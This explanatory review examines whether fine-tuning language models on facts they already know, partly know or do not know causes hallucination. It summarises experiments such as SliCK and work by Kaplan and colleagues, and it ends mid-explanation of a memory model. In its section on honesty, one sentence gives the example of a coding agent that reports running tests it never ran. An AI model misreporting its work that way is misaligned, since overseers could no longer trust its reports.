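# Should Alignment Training Concentrate on What a Model Already Knows, Guesses at, or Cannot Do?

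## What does it mean for a model to know something, guess at it or fail at it?

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It learns which tokens tend to follow which from a very large body of text. Developers then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and behave as they intend, which is alignment training in the broad sense. This training uses a set of items (questions, tasks, requests), each with some signal about what a good response looks like.

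For any one model, an item falls into one of three classes. The model gets a known item right in all or nearly all attempts, an uncertain item right in only some, and a failed item wrong in every sampled attempt. Researchers usually call a failed item unknown when it is a fact. Developers can choose how much of each class to include in training, and the mix may affect calibration (whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right), hallucination (false statements presented as fact), honesty (whether the model reports accurately what it knows and what it has done) and generalization (whether the training carries over to items outside it). A mix that improves the model in one of these respects can make it worse in another.

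### The stages of training and their signals

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. The result is a base model, which can hold many facts without behaving like an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base had to continue a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then added text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the calendar of 2009.

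Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually follows, in which the model imitates target answers that people or other models have written. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that the training objective is still next-token prediction, but the text now consists of instructions paired with good responses. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) compares several training methods by the weight each gives to an example. SFT gives every target answer a weight of 1, whether or not the model already knew it.

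Preference training uses comparisons in which a person or another model judges which of two responses is better. Developers can train a reward model on thousands of these comparisons, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, without a separate reward model.

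In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model produces its own complete answers, called rollouts. An automatic check scores each one, for instance by comparing its final number with the correct one or running a program against tests.

Olmo 3, a model family whose makers released all the data and code, gives an idea of how training time is divided. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pre-training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of more carefully selected text, followed by a short extension to long documents. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, these stages took about 47 days, compared with about nine for SFT, DPO and RLVR together.

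The signals train the model differently on the same item. When the model always gets a question wrong, SFT supplies the right answer and trains the model to produce it. A comparison trains it toward whichever response the judge preferred, though both may be wrong. A score marks the model's own attempts as wrong but doesn't supply the right answer.

### Sorting items by sampling

Researchers test what a model knows by asking it the same question many times, because they can't read a list of its knowledge directly from the model. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, built a method called SliCK to do this and applied it to PaLM 2-M, a Google base model. Their questions came from EntityQuestions, a set of short factual questions built from Wikidata.

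A base model needs examples to answer in the right format, so each prompt began with four solved questions of the same type. The choice of examples affects the answers, so the researchers used 10 random four-example prompts for each question. With each prompt, they generated one greedy answer, which takes the model's most likely token at every step, and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which allows some randomness. This gave 10 greedy and 160 sampled answers per question.

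| Category | Definition | Real question (correct answer) | Some of the model's answers | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Every greedy answer is right | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) | Greedy: Ernest Holmes, repeatedly | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some greedy answers are right, but not all | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) | Greedy: Belmopan, Punta Gorda | 23% |
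| WeaklyKnown | No greedy answer is right, but at least one sampled answer is | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (journalist) | Greedy: film director, actor. Sampled: musician, journalist | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer of either type is right | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) | Greedy: Louisiana, New Mexico. Sampled: Washington, Texas | 36% |

HighlyKnown facts count as known items, MaybeKnown and WeaklyKnown facts as uncertain items, and Unknown facts as failed items. The labels are somewhat noisy because an answer counted as right only if it matched the reference exactly. When Gekhman and colleagues checked 100 answers that did not match, 90 were wrong and the other ten were paraphrases or answers at a different level of detail. The Unknown label was still fairly reliable, since the model got at most 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right even after fine-tuning on other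 questions.

For mathematics and code the counterpart is the pass rate, the share of rollouts on an item that the checker marks correct. A related measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k rollouts is correct. Researchers generate n rollouts, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k rollouts that contain no success. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the case of 50 correct rollouts out of 200. Pass@1 is then 0.25, and the formula gives a pass@10 of about 0.95. The guide itself prints 0.94, which is what comes out of the simpler expression 1 − (1 − 0.25)^10. That expression runs consistently a little low, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), where the estimator originated, points out.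 The formula also assumes that the rollouts are independent draws and that n is reasonably large next to k, two conditions that *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) spells out.

Pass@1 and pass@10 can give quite different impressions of the same problem. A model with a pass rate of 0.25 on a problem will usually get it wrong in one try, but ten tries will nearly always include a correct solution.

In reinforcement learning the sampled rollouts do double duty, since they class the item and also produce the update. A common method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. The model generates a group of rollouts on one item, each rollout gets a reward, and GRPO turns the reward into an advantage:

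advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes a rollout's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. These figures use the population standard deviation, as Bay and Yearick (2026) do in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) uses the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by one less than the group size, and this changes the advantages to +1.62 and −0.54.

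When none or all of the 8 answers in a group are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) A right-or-wrong reward therefore gives GRPO nothing to learn from in such a group.

### The class belongs to the model

Whether a model knows an item, guesses at it or fails it depends on the model and on when it is tested. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the average pass@1 of R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. If a developer had sorted problems into these classes before training, many of the labels would have been out of date by the end.

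Length limits also affect how often a model succeeds. At step 8,200 of that run, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and performance jumped. Presumably, some of the earlier failures were answers cut off by the limit. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance or Incompetence?*, accordingly assign a pass rate to a whole configuration, meaning the model with its tools, prompts and budget, and the software that runs it as an agent.

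Sampling error can also make an uncertain item look like a failed one. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, eight independent attempts will all fail in about 66% of cases, while 160 will all fail in only about 0.03%. Tian and colleagues ran five trials per task and note that one flipped result moves the pass rate by 20 percentage points. Using more varied prompts also helps. When Gekhman and colleagues used fewer than ten prompts, their Unknown category included more facts that the model could actually answer. Whether an item counts as "failed" therefore depends on the number of attempts and the conditions, and studies differ a lot on both.

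### Being right and being sure

A model's correctness is separate from its confidence. It can be right and sure, or right by a lucky guess. Wrong answers can also differ in confidence. On the question about Benedict, PaLM 2-M answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, which looks like guessing. On another question, it might give the same wrong answer every time.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied the second pattern. It defined an error as self-consistent if the greedy answer was wrong and 15 sampled answers all matched it in meaning. On a set of science questions, scattered errors became much rarer as Qwen and Llama models grew larger, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly.

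Self-consistent errors were also harder to detect. One standard detector samples several answers and measures how much their meanings vary. Tan and colleagues scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random correct answer as more trustworthy than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, this detector scored 0.88 on scattered errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. The low score is nearly guaranteed, because the detector relies on variation that self-consistent errors lack. A more informative result is that the score of a probe, a small classifier that works from the model's internal activations, fell from 0.92 to 0.79. This suggests that the model's internal state also separates self-consistent errors from knowledge less clearly than it separates scattered ones.

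*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, a 2026 study of medical concepts, found that more self-consistent models were more prone to known medical mistakes at a given level of benchmark performance. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict where the mistakes would occur.

Varied wrong answers and a consistent wrong answer may well need different treatment. When a model's samples disagree, training can use that disagreement as a signal to teach the model to hold back. A consistent wrong answer provides much less of a signal, so it may be better to correct the answer itself. Tan and colleagues did not test either remedy. The usual sorting methods cannot distinguish the two patterns, because SliCK labels both Unknown, and GRPO with a correctness reward gives zero both to eight different wrong answers and to eight copies of the same one.

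### Missing knowledge, failed recall and missing skill

Failed items also differ in why the model fails. It may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but be unable to produce it when asked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tried to separate these cases using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. It counted a fact as encoded if the model supplied it in more than half of its gradable answers after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it. It counted a fact as known if the model met the same threshold without that text on four separate questions, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. For example, a model might be able to say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail when asked which famous band first played there.

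Frontier models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly, and 11–12% even when they could reason first. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, compared with at most 20% of those not encoded. The test for encoding is generous, because one success in a heavily primed context is enough, and Wikipedia facts are relatively prominent. Small models also encoded far less, with Gemma 3 1B failing to encode 85% of the facts. Still, the result makes it likely that models have encoded some facts that look unknown under short direct questioning, as in SliCK.

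On tasks, a model can also fail because it lacks a skill. Tian and colleagues built fifteen professional data tasks that depend on private conventions, such as an arbitrary internal threshold, which no model could have learned from public text. Claude Opus 4.8, running as an agent, passed 0% of trials without a short document of those conventions and 68.0% with it. Without the document, it failed mostly because it did not know the conventions. The 32% of trials that failed with the document had some other cause, whether weak reasoning, clumsy use of tools or failure to find the file, and the study does not separate these. A pass rate does not distinguish any of these causes from missing knowledge, even though practice is a poor way to discover an arbitrary threshold and a document alone will not teach a missing skill.

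### Measuring calibration, hallucination and honesty

A model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three signals of confidence: the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens, the confidence it states in words, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. A model can be well calibrated on one signal and badly calibrated on another, so a claim about calibration means little unless it specifies which signal was used.

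The most common measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60, its confidence is 90% and it gets 42 (70%) right, so the gap is 0.20. On the other 40, its confidence is 60% and it gets 24 (60%) right, so there is no gap. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

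A known weakness of ECE is that a model can score zero even if its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. The model in this example gets 66 answers right overall, so its ECE would be zero if it put 66% on every answer. The Brier score is less prone to this weakness. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), averaged over all answers, and lower is better. Putting 66% on every answer would score 0.224, while putting 100% on the right answers and 0% on the wrong ones would score zero.

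Hallucination is different from calibration. A model that answers 97 of 100 questions correctly but assigns 60% probability to each answer makes only three false statements, yet its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.37, which is very poor. Another model that answers 30 correctly, with token probabilities that put 30% on each answer, has an ECE of zero. If it states every answer as fact, it still hallucinates 70 times.

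Several studies measure hallucination more narrowly, as a wrong answer to a question the model used to get right. Gekhman and colleagues use test accuracy as a proxy for this. Their training and test facts do not overlap, so fine-tuning should not teach the model any test answers, and a drop in accuracy mostly reflects facts the model knew before and no longer produces.

Abstention means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". It avoids a possible false statement, but when the model knows the answer, it also withholds a true one. Whether abstaining is honest depends on what the model knows, because honesty means accurately reporting what the model does and does not know, or has and has not done. A model can be mistaken without being dishonest, as when it confidently gives the same wrong capital in every sample. A coding agent that reports running tests it never ran is dishonest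 even if the code works.

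## Does fine-tuning on facts a model does not know make it hallucinate?

When SFT supplies an answer that the model could not have produced itself, the model may just learn a new fact. But by 2023 several researchers suspected that training a model to state facts it does not know might teach it to make claims without knowledge in general. Gekhman and colleagues, whose SliCK method sorts facts by how reliably a model already produces them, tested this in a controlled experiment in 2024.

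### The experiment

The researchers fine-tuned a PaLM 2 base model (PaLM 2-M in the preprint, PaLM 2-S in the published paper) on closed-book questions, which the model has to answer from memory. The questions covered 12 relations from EntityQuestions, such as where a place is located, who a person is married to and which music label represents a band. The researchers used seven other relations only for testing. They discarded five more that were too similar to the training relations, because training on where people were born, for example, might help the model answer where they died. They also removed any training question that shared a subject or an answer with a test question.

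Every training set contained 6,142 questions, and only the share of Unknown facts varied. That share was the same within each relation, so a set with more Unknown facts did not also have more questions about birthplaces. Each model trained for 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which point it reproduced every training answer. Gekhman and colleagues call this point convergence and compared it with early stopping, the common practice of keeping the version of the model that scores best on a separate development set. That version usually came from between the fifth and tenth epochs.

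### Unknown facts do their damage late

Test accuracy fell as the share of Unknown facts rose, regardless of how long the model was trained. The drop was larger after longer training, reaching 14 points.

This does not yet prove that Unknown facts are harmful. The dataset size was fixed, so a set with more Unknown facts had fewer Known ones (the three other SliCK categories taken together), and the model may just have had less useful material. To test this, the researchers removed the Unknown facts from each dataset and trained a new model on the remainder. For example, a set that was 25% Unknown was left with about 4,600 Known facts. Accuracy should go up if the Unknown facts were harmful and stay the same if they were merely useless.

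At early stopping, removing the Unknown facts from the training data made almost no difference. At convergence, models trained on the full datasets did clearly worse than those trained on the filtered ones, and the gap grew with the share of Unknown facts. Models trained on the filtered datasets lost very little accuracy between early stopping and convergence, which means long training alone was not enough to cause the damage.

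The timing arose because the model learned the Unknown answers much more slowly than the Known ones. At the best epoch, it had learned most of the Known training answers but only a small fraction of the Unknown ones, so most of the Unknown facts had not yet affected it.

Gekhman and colleagues then fitted a linear regression to the results from all their datasets, with one observation per epoch:

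test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (Known facts learned ÷ all training facts) − 8.3 × (Unknown facts learned ÷ all training facts)

For a dataset that is half Known and half Unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 36.9 + 7.3 × 0.5, or about 40.6%, if the model has learned all of the Known half and none of the Unknown half. Once the model has learned the Unknown half too, the formula subtracts 8.3 × 0.5 and gives 36.4%. In the actual run on such a dataset, accuracy was 43.0% at early stopping and 38.8% at convergence. The formula is therefore about 2.4 points too low in both cases, but the size of the drop is almost exactly right.

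The regression fits well, accounting for 86% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86). But successive epochs of one run resemble each other, so there are fewer independent observations than data points.

The damage also spread to the seven relations absent from training. For those, the formula became 36.2 + 3.2 × (share of Known facts learned) − 3.0 × (share of Unknown facts learned), with an R² of 0.95. The largest drop was about 6 points instead of 14. Learning where obscure places are made the model somewhat worse at recalling who founded a company, so a developer probably can't contain the problem by restricting new facts to one topic.

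### Is lower accuracy the same as more hallucination?

The main experiment measured accuracy, and the model had to answer every question. About a third of the test questions (3,462 of 10,481) were Unknown, and the model would miss nearly all of these however it was trained, so even a model that kept all its knowledge would have scored only about 67%.

The clearest evidence of hallucination comes from the 2,464 HighlyKnown test questions, which the base model had answered correctly with every prompt. After training to convergence on only Unknown facts, the model answered just 55.8% of these questions correctly and gave false answers to the other 1,090 or so. This is hallucination in the narrow sense that the study uses. The researchers did not determine whether the model had lost the facts it got wrong or still stored them but gave different answers.

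The original, broader suspicion was that the model would learn to bluff. A test that forces an answer to every question can't show this, because the model has no chance to decline. In a smaller experiment, Gekhman and colleagues allowed for abstention by replacing the answers to all the Unknown questions in the half-and-half dataset with "I don't know".

The resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions at early stopping and 55.6% at convergence, and got 61.8% of those right both times. Training to convergence therefore no longer reduced accuracy on the questions it answered. The same unknown questions were in the training data, so the harm seems to come from the answers the model has to imitate. However, correct answers at early stopping fell from 43.0% to about 36% of all test questions, while false answers fell from 57.0% to about 22%.

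*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing for bluffing. The researchers took long answers to ordinary requests from a set of crowd-written conversations and split each answer into separate claims. They counted a claim as known if the base model, Qwen 3 4B, could recall it in response to several differently worded questions. They built three versions of the training data, in which all, half or none of the claims that depended on factual knowledge were known. Each version had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals.

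| Known share of the claims | Refusals on 500 biography requests | Claims supported by evidence, biographies | Claims supported by evidence, wider set of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 79.0% |

The percentages exclude refusals. All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, yet the two that also imitated unknown claims almost never declined to write a biography, which looks a lot like bluffing. Reducing the share of known claims from half to none changed very little, so the linear trend that Gekhman and colleagues found does not hold in this setting.

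These results call for some caution because they come from one small model and one dataset. The model trained on known claims was also less informative, with 2,679 supported claims across all its biographies compared with 4,268 for the half-known version. Its training answers contained more claims on average than those for the version with no known claims (16.5 compared with 12.6), and the researchers did not control for this difference.

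Neither study measured how confident the models were in their answers, so the effect on calibration needs separate evidence.

### Does the effect appear in other models?

Gekhman and colleagues tested a single model, largely because the experiments took so much computation. Sorting the questions alone required generating more than 15 million answers. Later studies have found the same basic effect in several families of open models, although their results differ on how it grows and when it starts.

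The researchers had to infer what the model knew from its answers, which is a weakness of the original design. They decided against using invented facts, which are certain to be new. A false birthplace for Barack Obama, for example, contradicts something the model already knows, so training on it tests the effect of changing knowledge instead of adding to it. Facts about wholly invented people avoid this problem, but they are unlike most new facts, which concern people or places the model has already come across.

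In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They taught a model about some of these people in additional pre-training and withheld the others. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about both groups and tested it on people it knew about but had not seen in fine-tuning. Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5 1.5B, with checks on three other models of up to 32 billion parameters.

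When all the training facts of one type, such as majors, were unknown to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Its accuracy on real questions from EntityQuestions also fell. The two approaches have opposite weaknesses but agree, so the effect probably does not come from either the sorting method or the use of invented people.

As Dang and colleagues replaced more of the known facts of one type with unknown ones, accuracy again fell unevenly, slowly at first and then sharply once the unknown facts dominated. When they also removed the remaining known facts of that type, accuracy was much lower even with only a few unknown facts in the data. Removing those known facts raised the unknown share of the type but also reduced practice on known facts, which may explain part of the drop. Still, the result suggests that the overall share of unknown facts can be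 misleading. A dataset that is 5% unknown might do more damage if the unknown facts make up all of one type than if they are spread across many. Gekhman and colleagues could not have seen this because they kept the unknown share equal across relations.

Fine-tuning on a fact can make a model hallucinate even if the fact is not completely unknown to it. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) compared fine-tuning on well-known facts with fine-tuning on obscure ones. Its most careful experiment used questions about countries, sports and occupations. In training, the answer was always "USA" for countries, "soccer" for sports and "actor" for occupations. One training set asked about prominent subjects, such as Chrysler, and the other about obscure ones, such as an actor named Edwin Wallock. None of the test questions had these three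 answers, so the model could not score well by repeating them.

The model trained on prominent subjects reached 44.5% accuracy, compared with 37.4% for the model trained on obscure ones and 20.1% for the base model when simply prompted. The two trained models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions, and the difference appeared on the less popular ones. On this evidence, training on prominent subjects works better even when the goal is to answer questions about obscure ones.

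Popularity only roughly indicates what a model knows, and the model may never have learned some of the obscure facts. Ghosal and colleagues therefore ran a small simulation in which the model saw every fact in pre-training and could recall all of them in their original format. Fine-tuning on the least popular facts still gave about 10% lower accuracy than fine-tuning on the most popular. The gap narrowed with more pre-training, which suggests that it matters how firmly the model has stored a fact, not just whether it has stored it.

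### How safe is early stopping?

The most reassuring of the original findings, that Unknown facts are almost harmless if training stops early, has held up less well than the others.

Ghosal and colleagues tuned early stopping and other safeguards against overtraining separately for each dataset. On a set of history questions, a Llama model scored 61.4% when trained on the half of the data most familiar to it and 58.8% when trained on all the data. Adding the less familiar half therefore lowered accuracy, despite the early stopping and twice as much data.

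Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, trained Llama models for a single epoch on EntityQuestions. When the training facts were ones that Llama 3 8B never got right, accuracy was about 9 points lower after 1,920 training questions than after 240. The number of epochs is a poor guide to how much a model was trained. This study updated the model after every 8 questions, so one epoch of 1,920 questions meant 240 updates. Gekhman and colleagues updated theirs after every 128 questions and needed five epochs to make as many updates.

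*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes a still less favourable pattern, in which models fine-tuned on new individuals quickly got worse on individuals from pre-training and learned the new facts more slowly. In that case, there may be no point at which the model has learned something new without losing something old. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) treats this as a trade-off, and its learning rate (the size of each update) reflects both how fast the model learned unknown facts and how much it hallucinated afterwards.

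Early stopping therefore reduces the risk but does not remove it. It also depends on a development set that reveals the damage. Gekhman and colleagues point out that the best stopping point may differ from task to task, but a developer who trains a model on many tasks at once has to choose one point for all of them.

### Which known facts are best to train on?

If unknown facts are harmful, training only on the facts that the model knows best might help. Gekhman and colleagues tested this by building training sets from one SliCK category at a time, again with 6,142 questions each, and comparing them with a set that had the natural mix of categories in EntityQuestions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

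| Training facts | All test questions, early stopping | HighlyKnown questions, early stopping | MaybeKnown questions, early stopping | All test questions, convergence | HighlyKnown questions, convergence | MaybeKnown questions, convergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5 | 98.7 | 60.1 | 40.0 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6 | 98.4 | 69.9 | 43.2 | 97.5 | 68.2 |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2 | 95.0 | 59.2 | 35.4 | 73.5 | 55.8 |
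| Unknown only | 37.5 | 95.6 | 52.9 | 25.8 | 55.8 | 36.6 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 98.0 | 67.6 | 41.8 | 95.5 | 61.7 |

At early stopping, training on MaybeKnown facts, which the model gets right with some prompts and wrong with others, gave test accuracy 3.1 points higher than training on HighlyKnown facts. Accuracy on MaybeKnown test questions was 69.9% after training on MaybeKnown facts, compared with 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown ones. These questions are about 26% of the test, so they account for about 2.5 of the 3.1 points. Most of the rest comes from WeaklyKnown questions. Accuracy on HighlyKnown questions was only 0.3 points lower, because the model gets almost all of those right after either kind of training.

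Uncertain items are not always good training material. The model occasionally produces the right answer to WeaklyKnown questions when sampled, but training on these facts gave worse results than training on HighlyKnown facts. By convergence, accuracy on HighlyKnown questions had fallen from 95.0% to 73.5%. The useful facts were those the model could already produce as its first choice at least some of the time.

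Ye and colleagues have published the closest tests of this result on other models. They had each model complete 21 differently worded sentences about each fact, ten times per sentence, and sorted the facts by the share of correct completions instead of using SliCK. Their 2025 study used 1,920 training questions. An earlier paper, *60 Data Points are Sufficient to Fine-Tune LLMs for Question-Answering* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024), reported results for only 60. The next table shows accuracy on the relations used in training, grouped by how often the base model completed the training facts correctly.

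| Model and number of training questions | Never | Up to 25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | Over 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, 1,920 | 45.5 | 52.7 | **57.5** | 55.2 | 53.9 |
| Llama 3 70B, 1,920 | 40.8 | 51.0 | **54.9** | 54.1 | 51.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, 60 | 50.5 | **54.9** | 52.6 | 50.7 | 52.8 |
| Llama 2 13B, 60 | 42.7 | 50.7 | 52.4 | **53.0** | 51.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, 60 | 45.2 | 51.1 | 51.3 | **52.7** | 51.1 |
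| Qwen 2 7B, 60 | 47.9 | 49.3 | 55.0 | **58.4** | 57.4 |

With 1,920 questions, the middle of the range was best for both models, including on relations that were absent from training. These scores weight each level of knowledge equally, although the test set has far more poorly known facts than well-known ones. When the levels are weighted by their actual share of the test set, the same group is still best for both models. With this weighting, Llama 3 8B scores about 44% after training on the 25–50% group, compared with 39% for the best-known facts and 31% for facts it never got right.

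The reason is also similar to what Gekhman and colleagues found. Models tended to do best on test facts at the same level as their training facts. For example, Llama 3 8B answered 40% of the "up to 25%" test questions correctly after training on that level, but only 24% after training on the best-known facts. Models trained on facts from the middle of the range lost the least accuracy at either end.

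With 60 questions, the advantage of partly known facts is much less clear. The best level differs between models, and many of the gaps are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, which was often several points. Facts that the model never got right gave the lowest score in all four cases, although only barely for Llama 2 7B. On relations absent from training, that model did slightly worse after training on the 50–75% group than on the facts it never got right. The harm from unknown facts is therefore better supported than the advantage of partly known facts, which seems to require a larger training set.

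Ghosal and colleagues' finding that popular facts work best doesn't necessarily conflict with this. They split their data into halves, and the better-known half presumably contained both facts the model always got right and facts it sometimes got right. Their comparison doesn't show which kind produced the better results.

Selecting partly known facts may also not be worth the trouble. At early stopping, MaybeKnown facts beat the unsorted natural mix by only 0.1 points, which was not statistically significant. Ye and colleagues (2025) tried several sizes of random mixture, and the best scored 58.7% on the training relations, compared with 58.8% for the best sorted data. Sorting helped more when training ran long. At convergence, the natural mix had fallen to 41.8% while MaybeKnown facts still gave 43.2%, probably because the mix included WeaklyKnown and Unknown facts that the model had by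 then learned. For short factual questions, a developer who can tune the length of training and the size of the dataset therefore has little to gain from selecting partly known facts. If the developer expects to train for many epochs, there is good reason to at least remove the unknown ones.

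## Why does learning new facts damage old ones?

A developer who understands the cause of this damage may not have to discard the unknown facts, some of which may be worth learning. Researchers have proposed three explanations, and each predicts a different pattern of errors.

### Three explanations

The behavioural explanation comes from a 2023 talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. According to The Decoder, he described a pre-trained model as containing a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers off it. If a training question is about the genre of Star Wars and the model already has this fact, it learns to report facts it has. But if the question is about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film and the model has never come across the answer (*Solo*), it learns to answer without having the fact. Training on incorrect answers could teach it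 to withhold facts it does have.

Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument and described two possible results. The model might only memorise the new question and answer, which Goldberg considered harmless, or it might generalise and learn to make things up. Experiments by Gekhman and colleagues cast doubt on the idea that memorisation is harmless, since their models did worst after memorising the answers they had not known.

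Readers of Goldberg's essay raised other objections. One pointed out that in OpenAI's own InstructGPT study, SFT models hallucinated less than the base model. That study counted invented details in tasks such as summarising a supplied text, so it is weak evidence about recall. A better objection is that in Schulman's account, fine-tuning changes only how the model uses its stored facts, whereas ordinary fine-tuning updates every weight in the network.

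In the other two explanations, learning new facts changes the stored facts themselves. The capacity explanation is that a network has room for a limited number of facts, and new ones push out old ones when it is nearly full. If so, the damage should grow with the number of new facts and affect old facts of every kind. The interference explanation is that the network stores similar facts in overlapping ways, so learning one disturbs others like it. If so, new facts unlike anything the model knows should do little harm. By contrast, the behavioural explanation predicts roughly equal harm from any unknown facts, because all of them train the model to answer without knowledge.

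### Invented towns and random identifiers

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, by Guy Kaplan and colleagues, tests these predictions. The researchers first reproduced the damage in Qwen 2.5 1.5B by training it on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts from EntityQuestions. Accuracy on held-out HighlyKnown facts peaked at 93% within the first two epochs, then fell to 78% as the model learned the Unknown answers. A model trained only on the known facts finished at 95.8%. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters lost 11–12 points relative to their known-only versions.

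Accuracy fell more on facts that the model knew less securely, dropping from about 64% to 43% on held-out MaybeKnown facts. But accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts stayed at about 14% after training on the mixed data and dropped to 4–5% after training only on HighlyKnown facts. Removing unknown facts therefore protects what a model knows well, but training only on the best-known facts may make its weakest knowledge harder to access.

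To separate the three explanations, the researchers then taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names made from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The researchers used real countries, always worded the question the same way, and varied the number of new facts from a thousand to a million. The model learned all the facts in every case.

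Accuracy on held-out facts fell 39 points from its peak with a million name-like places, but only 0–4 points with identifiers at every size. Replacing the real countries with invented ones or random labels made almost no difference, so the damage depended on the names of the places and hardly at all on the answers.

The researchers also built two intermediate versions by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of these names and those of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

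| Names of the 10,000 new places | Similarity to real cities | Drop in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Invented names, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Invented names, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Invented names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence against the capacity explanation, at least at these sizes, because a million identifiers should take as much capacity to store as a million names. Larger models have more capacity, but they also lose old facts. When Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B on data in which one type of fact was entirely new, the model lost 74% of its accuracy on known facts of that type, although the new facts concerned at most 1,000 people.

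The result is also some evidence against the behavioural explanation, since every version of the experiment trained the model to answer questions whose answers it could not have known. But it doesn't rule that explanation out. Identifiers look nothing like town names, so the model could have learned to guess about identifiers without also guessing about ordinary names. The test also covered only facts the model already knew, whereas Schulman's main concern was what a model does when it doesn't know.

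### How overlap could cause forgetting

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory. The network represents each place by a vector, called its key, and each country by another vector. A matrix W links the two. To find the country for Milan, the network multiplies W by Milan's key, scores each country by comparing its vector with the result, and picks the country with the highest score.

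Training on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes W so that Bergadena's key leads to Greece. Because Milan's key passes through the same matrix, its scores change too:

change in a country's score for Milan = learning rate × (effect of the new answer on that country) × (overlap of the keys for Bergadena and Milan)

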